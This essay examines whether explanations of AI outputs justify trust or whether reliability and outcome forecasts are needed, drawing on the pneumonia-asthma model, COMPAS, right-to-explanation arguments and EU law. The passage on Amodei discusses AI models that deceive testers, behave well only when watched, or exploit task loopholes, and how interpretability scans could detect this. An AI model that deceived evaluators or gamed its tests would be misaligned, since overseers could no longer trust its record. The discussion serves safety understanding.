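# Whether explaining AI outputs is enough to justify trust, or their consequences must also be forecast

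## What it means to be justified in trusting AI advice

AI systems advise doctors on whom to admit to hospital, lenders on whom to refuse and recruiters on whom to interview. Large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, advise anyone on almost anything. People can seldom check the advice fully before acting, so they must decide whether to trust it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what evidence could justify that decision. Part of the disagreement comes from treating several questions as one, and a medical case from the 1990s helps to separate them.

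### The pneumonia model and the asthmatic patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project, spread over several institutions, that tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Each program estimated a patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Outpatient care saves money and spares patients the dangers of a hospital stay. The most accurate programs were neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting many internal weights. A less accurate program learned explicit if-then rules, and according to one of them, a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

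The rule was medically absurd, but it was true of the data. Pneumonia patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up this pattern, the neural networks must have too. They could have repaired that one error, but they could not see which other errors of the same kind the networks contained. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment and been rated low risk as a result. So the team decided not to use the networks on patients and instead used logistic regression, a simpler statistical method whose weights a person can read and correct.

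Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, covering 14,199 patients, with a newer method that is accurate and still readable. Their model adds up separate contributions:

score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The model adds up 56 contributions, 46 from single features and 10 from pairs of features, and a doctor can view each one as a graph. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the total score s to a probability of death. The baseline score is about −2.2, a risk of roughly 10 per cent; a patient whose contributions add up to +1 has a risk of about 23 per cent. The contribution of asthma was negative, so the new model had learned the old pattern, and the authors proposed either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand.

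Suppose a man arrives with pneumonia and a history of asthma, the unrepaired model scores him as low risk, and a doctor wonders whether to send him home.

The doctor can fully explain why the model gave this score. The asthma graph lowers the total because asthmatic patients in the data died less often. But the model has no term for intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues state that it rests on correlation and that human experts have to work out the causes themselves.

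The researchers tested the model on 4,352 patients they had set aside. It reached an AUC of 0.857, which means that, given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time. No other method in the comparison did better. The asthma problem does not show up in this figure, because the asthmatics in the test group had presumably received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so low risk scores for them counted as successes.

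The model does not estimate what will happen to this man if he goes home. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, describe the case as the right answer to the wrong question. The data could show how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but the users wanted to know how likely he was to survive without it. The original researchers stated in 1997 that they were assuming the two answers were close for low-risk patients. That assumption fails for asthmatics, and *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) concludes that they would probably do worse at home than the model predicted.

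Lasko and colleagues also fault the 2015 paper for patching the asthma term instead of pointing out that the model was answering a different question. This is a little harsh, since the paper does note that asthmatics run a much higher risk if not hospitalised. But the criticism of the patch seems right. A term adjusted by hand records an expert's opinion of what would happen to patients at home, and data on hospital patients cannot test that opinion.

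### Trust, reliance and warrant

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define trust more narrowly than everyday speech, where the word can mean anything from a vague good feeling to a considered bet. On their definition, a person trusts a system when she believes it will keep to a certain contract and accepts that she could be harmed if it does not. A contract is anything the system is supposed to do, such as classify cases correctly, treat applicants of different races alike, or keep personal data private. There is no trust when nothing is at stake, so they dismiss experiments that merely ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

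This definition is useful because it requires someone to name the contract. The pneumonia model was very good at ranking patients by their risk of death under the usual hospital care, but it would have failed under a different contract, which was to pick out patients who could safely go home. Whether the model is trustworthy depends on which contract is meant, and the test result is evidence only about the ranking.

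In this vocabulary, a system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, whether or not anybody trusts it. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of 43 conference papers, that other writers use the word for the user's impression of a system, which can differ widely from its actual trustworthiness. For Jacovi and colleagues, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They suggest testing this by measuring a person's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. Trust that came from an attractive screen layout would not change, so it would be unwarranted even if the model were excellent.

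Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, reply that a causal link does not determine how much trust is appropriate. A doctor's confidence might respond to the quality of a system and still be far too high. They therefore also require justification, meaning good grounds for believing that the system is trustworthy. Together, the two demands mean that trust is warranted, or justified, when it rests on good evidence that the system will do what the person trusts it to do.

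Relying on a system means acting on its output, whatever one thinks of the system. A doctor whose hospital requires her to follow a risk score relies on it even if she believes it is worthless. Ferrario and Loi treat trust as reliance without monitoring, so a doctor who double-checks every score relies on the system but trusts it little. Jacovi and colleagues use "reliance" more narrowly, for things to which nobody attributes intentions, such as a stool one sits on. Reliance is appropriate when people follow good advice and reject bad advice. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) emphasizes appropriate reliance because, when a human makes the final decision, the system's accuracy carries over to that decision only if the human knows when to overrule the system.

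Good evidence for trusting an AI system might come from its reasoning or from its observed behaviour, a distinction that Jacovi and colleagues draw and illustrate with doctors. One doctor earns trust by citing respectable studies for what she recommends, another through a long history of correct diagnoses. To base trust on an AI system's reasoning, a user must understand how the model actually reached its output and already have some idea of what good reasoning on the matter looks like. So a layman can follow every step of a small decision tree for an expert task and still not know whether to trust it.

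Trust based on behaviour is trust in an evaluation, and it is only as good as the match between the cases tested and the cases to come. In January 2026 researchers gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, and asked how urgently the patient should seek care. They ran every case in sixteen variants, with and without test results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports that in 128 runs of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and bacterial meningitis, the service never advised less than the emergency department. For a worsening asthma attack, it advised less urgent care in 28 of 32 runs. This was a single scenario, so it doesn't establish a general failure rate for asthma, but a tester who had tried only the four textbook cases would have reported no failures on emergencies.

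Often there is no known right answer against which to keep a track record. For these cases, Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing how stable a single recommendation is. They ask a language model the same question repeatedly, then reorder or reword the options, then add detail to the situation, then move to related situations. They say a recommendation has no warrant if it changes when the options are reordered, and strong warrant if it survives every stage. Warrant in this sense is a property of the recommendation, not of anyone's trust in it. Vardi and Sedoc rightly distinguish it from truth, since a stable answer can still be wrong, as with the pneumonia model, which would have rated asthma as protective however often one asked.

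### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is an account of why a system produced a given output, in terms a person can follow. People can understand some models by inspecting them directly. For others, someone has to produce an explanation afterward, by using a separate method or asking the model itself. Researchers call this a post hoc explanation.

Models simple enough to read include short decision trees, lists of rules, and sums of graphs like the pneumonia model. Their explanation is the computation itself, so nobody needs to check that the two match. But these models quickly become harder to read as they grow. Ferrario and Loi doubt that a decision tree with a thousand nodes is any easier to follow than other models. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts hospital readmission, has over 4,000 terms, and their paper had room for only the six most important for each of three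 patients.

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a number meant to represent how much that part contributed to the output. One method is to alter the input piece by piece and record how the output changes. For images and text, the result is often a saliency map, which highlights the most influential pixels or words. Such a map can mark a patch of lung on an X-ray without showing what about the patch mattered.

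Language models can also give self-explanations, which are written accounts of why they gave their answers. The instructions in the ChatGPT Health test required one, and one explanation given for the mistaken asthma advice was that the patient could "still speak in full sentences". The physicians based their reference answer on other facts in the same case. The patient had low oxygen, a poor peak flow and raised carbon dioxide, which together indicate that breathing is about to fail. Readers can easily read too much into a model's explanations. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the announcement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, quotes one of them as saying that the system had identified early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation. The explanations printed with the study are milder. In several of them, the model wrote that the patient was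 not in obvious respiratory failure and advised prompt medical attention.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The model generates each word based on the words before it, so this text can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the text is faithful only if it reports what actually determined the answer, and it can sound plausible without doing so. The same is true of any post hoc explanation.

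Researchers can also study a network's internals. In probing, they train a small separate program to read information from the network's internal activity, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the program succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, although the network may not use it. Other researchers examine what makes individual neurons respond. This work is slow because, as Buijsman explains, a network performs too many operations for anyone to survey, and a single operation seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. Philosophers call this condition epistemic opacity. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works, either because its design is simple or through study of this kind.

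### Predicting the model and predicting the world

A good explanation should, among other things, make it possible to predict what the model will output on another input. An explanation's simulatability is the extent to which it does this. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures simulatability by having people and other language models predict a model's answers with and without its explanations.

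*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates a similar measurement with heart disease. One model answers a question about a patient and explains its answer. A second model reads the explanation and predicts how the first will answer when some of the patient's details are different. The explanation is scored by how much it improves these predictions, and the study found that self-explanations carried useful information for every model it evaluated. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the first model's answer, even if that answer is wrong, so a model that was wrong about every patient in some consistent way could still receive a perfect score for its explanations.

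An outcome forecast predicts what will happen if someone follows a recommendation, compared with the alternatives. In medicine, this means estimating the risk to a patient with given characteristics under each treatment the doctor might choose. Statisticians have several names for this task, one of which is the title of the paper *Prediction under interventions* (2023). These estimates are hard to check because each patient receives only one course of treatment, and nobody observes how the patient would have fared under another.

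The case of the asthmatic patient shows the difference between predicting a model's output and predicting what will happen to the patient. Anyone who has looked at the pneumonia model's asthma graph can correctly predict that it would output a higher risk if the same man had no asthma. But the graph does not help them predict whether he will be alive in a month if he goes home tonight.

Much of the dispute about explanation and trust arises because an explanation concerns the model, while a forecast concerns the world. Explanations are still useful. In the 1990s, a readable rule made the researchers suspicious. They then forecast what would happen if asthmatic patients stayed at home, using knowledge of how hospitals treat such patients that the explanation did not supply. A forecast may also come from an AI system, in which case somebody has to ask why anyone should believe it.

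Writers have taken four main positions on when trust in AI advice is justified. On the explanation view, which Buijsman finds in Vredenburgh, Lazar and Vaassen among others, people may rely on AI in high-stakes decisions only if someone can explain the result to those it affects. Durán and Jongsma, London and Krishnan hold the reliability view, that a system that has proved accurate enough deserves trust whether or not anyone can explain its outputs. On the forecast view, trust in a recommendation depends on a prediction of its consequences and those of the alternatives. Others argue that no explanation will be adequate once a system's reasoning exceeds human comprehension.

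## The view that trust requires an explanation

People who ask for explanations of AI advice usually have one of two concerns. Some worry that a system may be right for bad reasons, as the pneumonia model was about asthma, and will fail when circumstances change. Others think that people who have to live with a decision are entitled to know the reasons for it, even if it is correct. An engineer looking for errors and an applicant whom a bank has turned down need different explanations, so a company could give the engineer what he or she needs without giving the applicant a useful explanation.

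### Catching errors before they do harm

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and referred to the type of X-ray machine. Presumably the word was associated with illness because hospitals use portable machines on patients too sick to move. As with asthma, a test at the same hospitals would not expose the flaw, but accuracy could drop sharply at hospitals with different equipment.

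Rudin wants developers to build models that people can read, rather than add explanations to such systems. A post hoc explanation, as she uses the term, is typically a second, simpler model that imitates the first. She objects, "Explanations must be wrong." If the imitation matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where.

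An imitation can also match the original's outputs while computing them from different inputs. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, estimates the risk that a person will be arrested again. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce the scores of a program that doesn't. It is hard to establish whether COMPAS uses race, because its formula is a trade secret.

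Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is three rules that predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise they predict no arrest. On records from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance that a COMPAS form contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73 per cent. A judge who reads the three rules can also see that they leave out the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS leaves it out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

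A computer found the rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for each added rule. If λ is 0.01, the search program, CORELS, adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS can't try every possible list because there are far too many, so it uses mathematical theorems to discard most of them without checking them. It found the best list for the Broward data in under a minute.

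Rudin thinks that models this simple can often compete with complex ones, and she offers a reason. Because data are limited, many quite different models will usually come within a small margin of the best accuracy on a given set of data. She calls all the models within that margin the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. This argument doesn't prove that such a model exists, and it is most convincing for tables of meaningful facts such as ages and convictions, where she reports that simple and complex methods usually performed about equally well. Images are harder, but her colleagues built a network for them that compares parts of a photograph, such as a bird's head or throat, with parts of examples it has learned, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks from which they derived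 it.

Rudin therefore proposes that the law should forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how well readable methods perform on the same task.

The X-ray case complicates her argument, because she writes that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed the network's use of the word "portable". Imperfect explanations can therefore catch errors, and a hospital that has no readable model would be foolish to refuse them. But one revealing explanation is enough to catch an error, whereas a doctor who wants to trust the model's next answer needs explanations that are right nearly every time. Rudin is right that an imitation of the model does not guarantee this.

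### Inspecting models that nobody can read

Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but nobody has a readable program that can do what large language models now do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies the argument from error to large language models. He writes that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the training conditions, but they poorly understand the mechanisms that emerge, which consist of billions of numbers.

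Amodei argues that many of the dangers of AI follow from this ignorance. Developers cannot rule out harmful behaviour that they cannot predict, and they discover ways of tricking a model into giving dangerous information only by trying them. His most important example is deceit. Testers can question a model and watch what it does, but they cannot rely on its outward behaviour when they are looking for a tendency to deceive. He compares such testing to asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

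This is a serious problem for basing trust on a track record, because a system that behaved well only when tested would still have an excellent record. More tests of the same kind would not make that record better evidence. Looking inside the model could provide a different kind of evidence. Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that would detect tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as more ordinary weaknesses. He adds that developers should be very hesitant to train a model on the scan results. Training on them would destroy their value as an independent check, just as an exam no longer shows what students know once they have seen the questions.

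When Amodei wrote, the practical evidence was modest. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools. But the teams knew the model had a flaw, and success with the tools does not show that they were necessary. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

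Specialists would use Amodei's scan to diagnose the whole model. The scan would not give a patient or a borrower reasons she could follow for a particular piece of advice. She would have to rely on the specialists' judgment, as she does for the safety of a drug. This may well be enough to justify her trust, but it would not help someone who wants to dispute a decision.

### What people are owed

Suppose a bank's model estimates that a woman applying for a loan has an 18 per cent chance of defaulting. The bank lends only to people below 10 per cent, so it refuses her. Suppose also that the forecast is as good as such forecasts get, and eighteen of every hundred applicants with her score do default. The bank might even forecast, correctly, that people in her position end up better off without the loan.

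She still does not know what to do next. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in her situation lack the means of "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and to navigate the rules. The applicant cannot plan, because she does not know whether the bank considers her debts relative to her income or something else. She also cannot correct a mistake. If the bank's records include a debt that she has already repaid, the 18 per cent may be accurate for people with such a record, but her record is wrong. She has no say in the rules themselves, since she cannot object to the use of her postcode, for example, if she does not know that the bank uses it.

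Vredenburgh illustrates this predicament with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. She limits her claim to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and banks, when people need credit to carry out their plans. She argues that power in these institutions is legitimate only if people can adapt to the rules and contest errors.

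Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to contest decisions, against the objection that evidence of unfairness is enough and that audits can supply it more cheaply. Her example is Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder whom several employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after he took personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint, but most people would not know why the score mattered or what was objectionable about using it. They need the employer to state the rule and the reasons for it, which Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation.

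To plan ahead, she says, people need causal explanations of what generally leads borrowers to repay their loans, not of how the model works internally. This brings her view closer to the forecast view than the word "explanation" suggests, because the applicant wants to know what would happen if she changed her finances. But even an accurate forecast of whether she will default would not tell her what the bank's rule was or whether it was defensible.

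Explanations of this kind have to be both true and easy to understand, and giving everyone a personal one would be expensive. Vredenburgh would therefore require only a general description of the rules, with free experts to help people use it. She points to a system the Australian government used to look for welfare fraud. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so people with seasonal work appeared to have earned too much in weeks when they had earned little or nothing. Once the general method was public, people could correct their debt notices without being told how the system had handled their own cases.

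When the system is a complex model, Vredenburgh would accept rules drawn from a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin's objection applies here. If the simpler model uses income when the bank's model relies on debts, the applicant may spend a year improving the wrong thing. Vredenburgh recognises that false explanations are useless or harmful. For high-stakes decisions about harms or entitlements, she would forbid procedures that give people no opportunity to learn how to satisfy the rules. An unreliable imitation seems unlikely to provide that opportunity. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* goes further and concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models.

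Other philosophers start from different values. According to Buijsman, Vaassen argues that people need explanations to keep shaping their lives according to their own goals and preferences. The applicant has to decide whether to wait, apply elsewhere or give up her plan, and she can only guess which is best if the refusal comes without an explanation. Lazar is concerned that AI systems create new relations of power and intensify old ones. He holds that power must meet "standards of procedural legitimacy and proper authority". On this view, good results do not make up for missing reasons, just as governing well does not give a ruler the right to govern.

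Chan applies a similar argument to medicine, where doctors and patients are supposed to decide together. He thinks respect for a patient's dignity and autonomy requires being able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, add that medical AI depends on a chain of trust, in which the patient trusts the doctor's use of the system and the doctor needs sufficient reason to trust the system. Opacity weakens the second link, and a plausible but false explanation may be worse, because it creates unfounded confidence.

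The medical argument damages the forecast view less than the loan case does. A patient choosing between surgery and drugs mostly wants to know what is likely to happen under each, and a good forecast gives her much of what she needs to weigh the options by her own values. She might still reasonably ask whether the forecast took her kidney disease into account. But she uses the forecast to make her own decision, whereas the bank uses its forecast to decide about the applicant.

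### Buijsman's argument from outcomes

Arguments from autonomy and legitimacy may not persuade someone who cares only about results. Buijsman therefore grants that a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcomes often enough, an idea he takes from the philosopher John Rawls, and tries to show that accurate but opaque systems often fail to meet that standard.

Buijsman starts with appropriate reliance. People often fail to overrule a system when they should, and he cites experiments in which an accurate system left their decisions no better or even made them worse. Explanations should help by making an output easier to check. Ferrario and Loi define trust as reliance without monitoring, so they doubt that explanations give doctors more justified trust in an AI system. But they think explanations may give the public more reason to trust the doctor and the system together. On their account,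 patients can trust medical AI only if they trust doctors not to rely on it without any monitoring.

Buijsman admits that in many experiments the usual explanations made little or no difference to people's decisions. He replies that the participants did not get better at predicting the system's outputs either. The explanations had not produced understanding, so we learn little from the experiments about what understanding would do. This is a fair reply, but it leaves him with little direct evidence. He has a few studies of explanations that researchers designed for a particular task, and the general observation that people probably would not bother to explain themselves to one another if it did not help.

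He next argues that explanations help people correct mistakes. If the bank has the wrong figure for the applicant's debts, she can point this out once she sees the data. If the figures are right but the reasoning is bad, she needs to know the reasoning to challenge it. A successful challenge can also expose a flaw that affects other applicants, so over time a system that people can challenge may produce better decisions than one that was more accurate when the bank installed it.

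One proposal would avoid the need for explanations by letting people suggest a different dividing line between approval and refusal. The system would then have to justify its own line over theirs. Buijsman objects that with an opaque system nobody knows exactly where the existing line runs, or why the alternative would be better. He concedes, though, that engineers can diagnose some errors from outputs alone. When Tesla's software took the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess. He also concedes that the hope of using explanations for precise repairs may be partly "wishful thinking", since developers have few ways to change a neural network other than retraining it.

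These arguments seem to lead to a ban. If high-stakes decisions require explainable AI, and nobody can yet explain the most advanced systems properly, then nobody should use them for such decisions. Buijsman avoids this conclusion by requiring that people be able to explain the decision, not the AI. He would rule out most systems whose output is more or less the decision itself, with a human there to approve it, and he gives three examples of a better arrangement:

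- A system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and useful tests. Doctors make the diagnosis from the test results.
- In a Swedish breast-screening trial, an AI system and a radiologist examined each scan independently, and either could send a woman for further tests.
- A health insurer's system automatically pays claims with high scores. An employee examines the rest without AI assistance, so every rejection has a human reason behind it.

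This may concede too much. If the sepsis system fails to suggest the test that would have found an infection, the doctors can still explain their decision by citing the tests they ran, but the decision will be wrong. When only the AI flags a scan, nobody can tell the woman what it found suspicious, although Buijsman counts the flag as a high-stakes decision because false alarms are harmful. The insurer's employees can guess that the system gave a low score to every claim they receive.

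The proposal still answers Vredenburgh's worry quite well. A bank could let a model approve loans and leave every refusal to an employee who has to give reasons. But Rudin worries about unnoticed flaws, and a system that influences which tests doctors run can be right for bad reasons just as easily as one that recommends treatment. The arrangement also requires a person who can make the decision competently without the AI's answer, and no such person exists when a system is valuable because it finds what people cannot. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system produces better results despite these difficulties, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it, which leaves him with the arguments about what people are owed.

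### What European law requires

European law imposes a duty to explain decisions and a duty to consider their consequences in advance. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Elanor Taylor notes in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that lawyers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

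The EU Court of Justice answered much of that question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data in a form the customer could understand, and that providing a complex formula was not enough. If the firm claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

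The words "actually applied" seem to exclude an imitation that reaches the same score by a different method. But the court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. Rudin considers such explanations inadequate. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. But the smallest change that would help varies from person to person, and another change may be easier for her than the one the bank mentions. She also would not learn why the bank thinks its rule is appropriate, which she needs to know to challenge it.

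The GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly cover decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output, if the Act classes the system as high-risk and the decision significantly affects someone. That person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This is close to what Buijsman asks for, since the explanation concerns the decision and AI's part in it, and need not cover the model's internal workings.

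Article 27 of the Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. They must identify who is likely to be affected and what specific harms those people could suffer, and plan what to do if the harms occur. A bank, for example, would have to consider whether its model might wrongly deny credit to some groups. But this forecast covers the system's use in general, so it would not tell an applicant who was refused credit what will happen to her.

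Not all of these duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for credit scoring and similar uses now begin on 2 December 2027, so a bank does not yet have to carry out the Article 27 assessment. It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies, because it is listed among the Act's remedies rather than with the duties on high-risk systems, but covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. For now, the applicant's secure legal basis is the GDPR, as the court interpreted it in 2025.

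### The objection that human decisions are opaque too

Loan officers, judges and doctors often cannot accurately explain their decisions. Doctors have also long used treatments without knowing why they work. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Alex London asks why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people do.

Vredenburgh can deny that she applies a double standard. Her argument covers every powerful institution that people cannot avoid, including those run entirely by people, like Kafka's court. Welfare offices already employ caseworkers because the rules are hard to understand, and American lenders already have to give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. She would ask the same of a bank whether a model or an employee had made the decision. She thinks the standard for algorithms could even be stricter, because explanations of algorithms are easier to produce.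 That is doubtful for complex models, since the explanations that are easy to produce are often the kind that Rudin distrusts.

Buijsman replies that a human explanation can be useful even if it does not accurately describe the person's reasoning. When a loan officer gives a reason, others can check whether it is a good one and whether it fits the facts. A doctor who does not know how a drug works can likewise say why she chose it for this patient. This is a good answer when the question is whether the decision is justified, but it is weaker against the worry about hidden errors, because a person, like a machine, can give a respectable reason for a decision that had another cause.

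Some human decisions have no criteria that anyone could write down in advance, and the people making them have to discover what matters as they go. An editor choosing among manuscripts might be in this position. Cordasco and Véliz argue that such people will decide less well if they may act only on reasons that others can verify, and that AI systems face a similar trade-off. So the interest in self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may require an explanation in particular cases. Taylor is also sceptical, and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract.

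This objection is stronger against a universal right to an explanation than against the refused applicant's claim to one. A bank can state its lending criteria in advance, and Rudin's evidence suggests that it may lose little or no accuracy by using a readable model. Where the criteria are open-ended, or where only an opaque system performs well, requiring an explanation may lead to worse decisions, and defenders of the requirement have to say how much worse they would accept.

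## The view that tested reliability is enough

Defenders of the reliability view see little reason to give up accuracy for the sake of explanations. Alex London defended this view for medical AI in 2019, citing medicine's long history of treatments that nobody could explain. Buijsman summarises London as arguing that patients suffer when hospitals choose a less accurate system because it is easier to explain.

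### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years and are still unsure why it works. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give paracetamol as another example. They think people trust such drugs because of the clinical trials behind them and the institutions that approve them. Approval by the American drug regulator would inspire little trust if the public thought the agency did not care about patients' safety.

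Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed this was false. In an American trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and retinol, which many expected to protect them. They had higher rates of cancer and death than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

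This history is a good reason to distrust explanations that nobody has tested, but the comparison with drugs also sets a high standard for AI. In a drug trial, researchers give the treatment to randomly chosen patients and compare their outcomes with those of the other patients. The usual test of an AI system only measures how often its output matches the known answer in old cases. The pneumonia model passed such a test, and relying on it would still have sent asthmatic patients home.

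London accepts the higher standard. He would limit each system to the tasks that tests show it performs accurately, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants trials that compare the system with ordinary care and measure patients' health. In his view, a hospital might have used the pneumonia model to find patients who needed more than the usual care, but not to decide who could do without that care.

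### Computational reliabilism

In the theory of knowledge, reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A woman with good eyesight can be justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her even if she knows nothing about the optic nerve. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies this idea to medical AI and calls the result computational reliabilism. In the paper's example, medical staff are justified in believing that an algorithm has calculated the right chemotherapy dose if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time.

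Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot replace reliability. Suppose a second program draws a heatmap to show how an opaque program classifies skin cancers. A doctor using the heatmap needs a reason to believe it, and the second program may be as opaque as the first. This is a good argument against post hoc explanations, but it does not apply to the readable models that Rudin recommends, because they need no second program.

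Doctors therefore need other evidence that the algorithm is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or comes from something incidental, such as a poor simplification.
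- **Past implementations:** developers consider how well similar designs, code and methods have worked before, including the failures.
- **Expert knowledge:** people who know the field judge the system and its results.

The list requires much more than a high test score. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a technical test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality.

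Durán and Jongsma suggest transparency as a further indicator and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. This seems hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. In *Response to our reviewers*, they list the use of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency among the worries several commentators shared.

Their formal definition is also weaker than it looks. Under it, the next results are more likely to be trustworthy if they come from a reliable system than if the earlier good results were luck. A doctor could accept this and still not know how reliable a system has to be, or how many good results it takes to rule out luck.

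A reliable result also does not settle what to do. If an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, some doctors will give antibiotics immediately, while others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups are trying to be safe. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors can be justified in believing an output without being justified in acting on it.

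### Fairness without explanations

Krishnan (2020) objects to requiring interpretability, partly because the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. According to Buijsman, she also argues that people can get what they want from explanations in other ways. Decision-makers who want justification can get it from a reliable process, and those who want to prevent discrimination can compare the system's results for different groups and correct any bias they find. A bank could discover this way that its model rejects more women than men with the same repayment prospects, without knowing how the model works.

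Babic and colleagues think that people can trust an unexplained model if it is reliable and justifiable. By justifiable they mean, roughly, that there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms. For a program that allocates donor organs, people should ask whether the right patients get them. They also imagine a simple, transparent program that allocates organs fairly except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this program would trust it less, and they take this to show that understanding does not guarantee trust.

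This example also counts against relying on results alone. A reader of the program would notice the red car at once, but someone comparing outcomes would find the problem only if the hospital had recorded what its patients drive. Krishnan's method works well for detecting discrimination that people already suspect and have the data to check.

### Running the model instead of reading it

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further than the other defenders of reliability and argues that interaction with a black box is both necessary and sufficient for trust. He takes the idea of a contract from Jacovi and colleagues and has it specify the tasks, the kind of data and the standard of success. A model's trustworthiness is then a probability:

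P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

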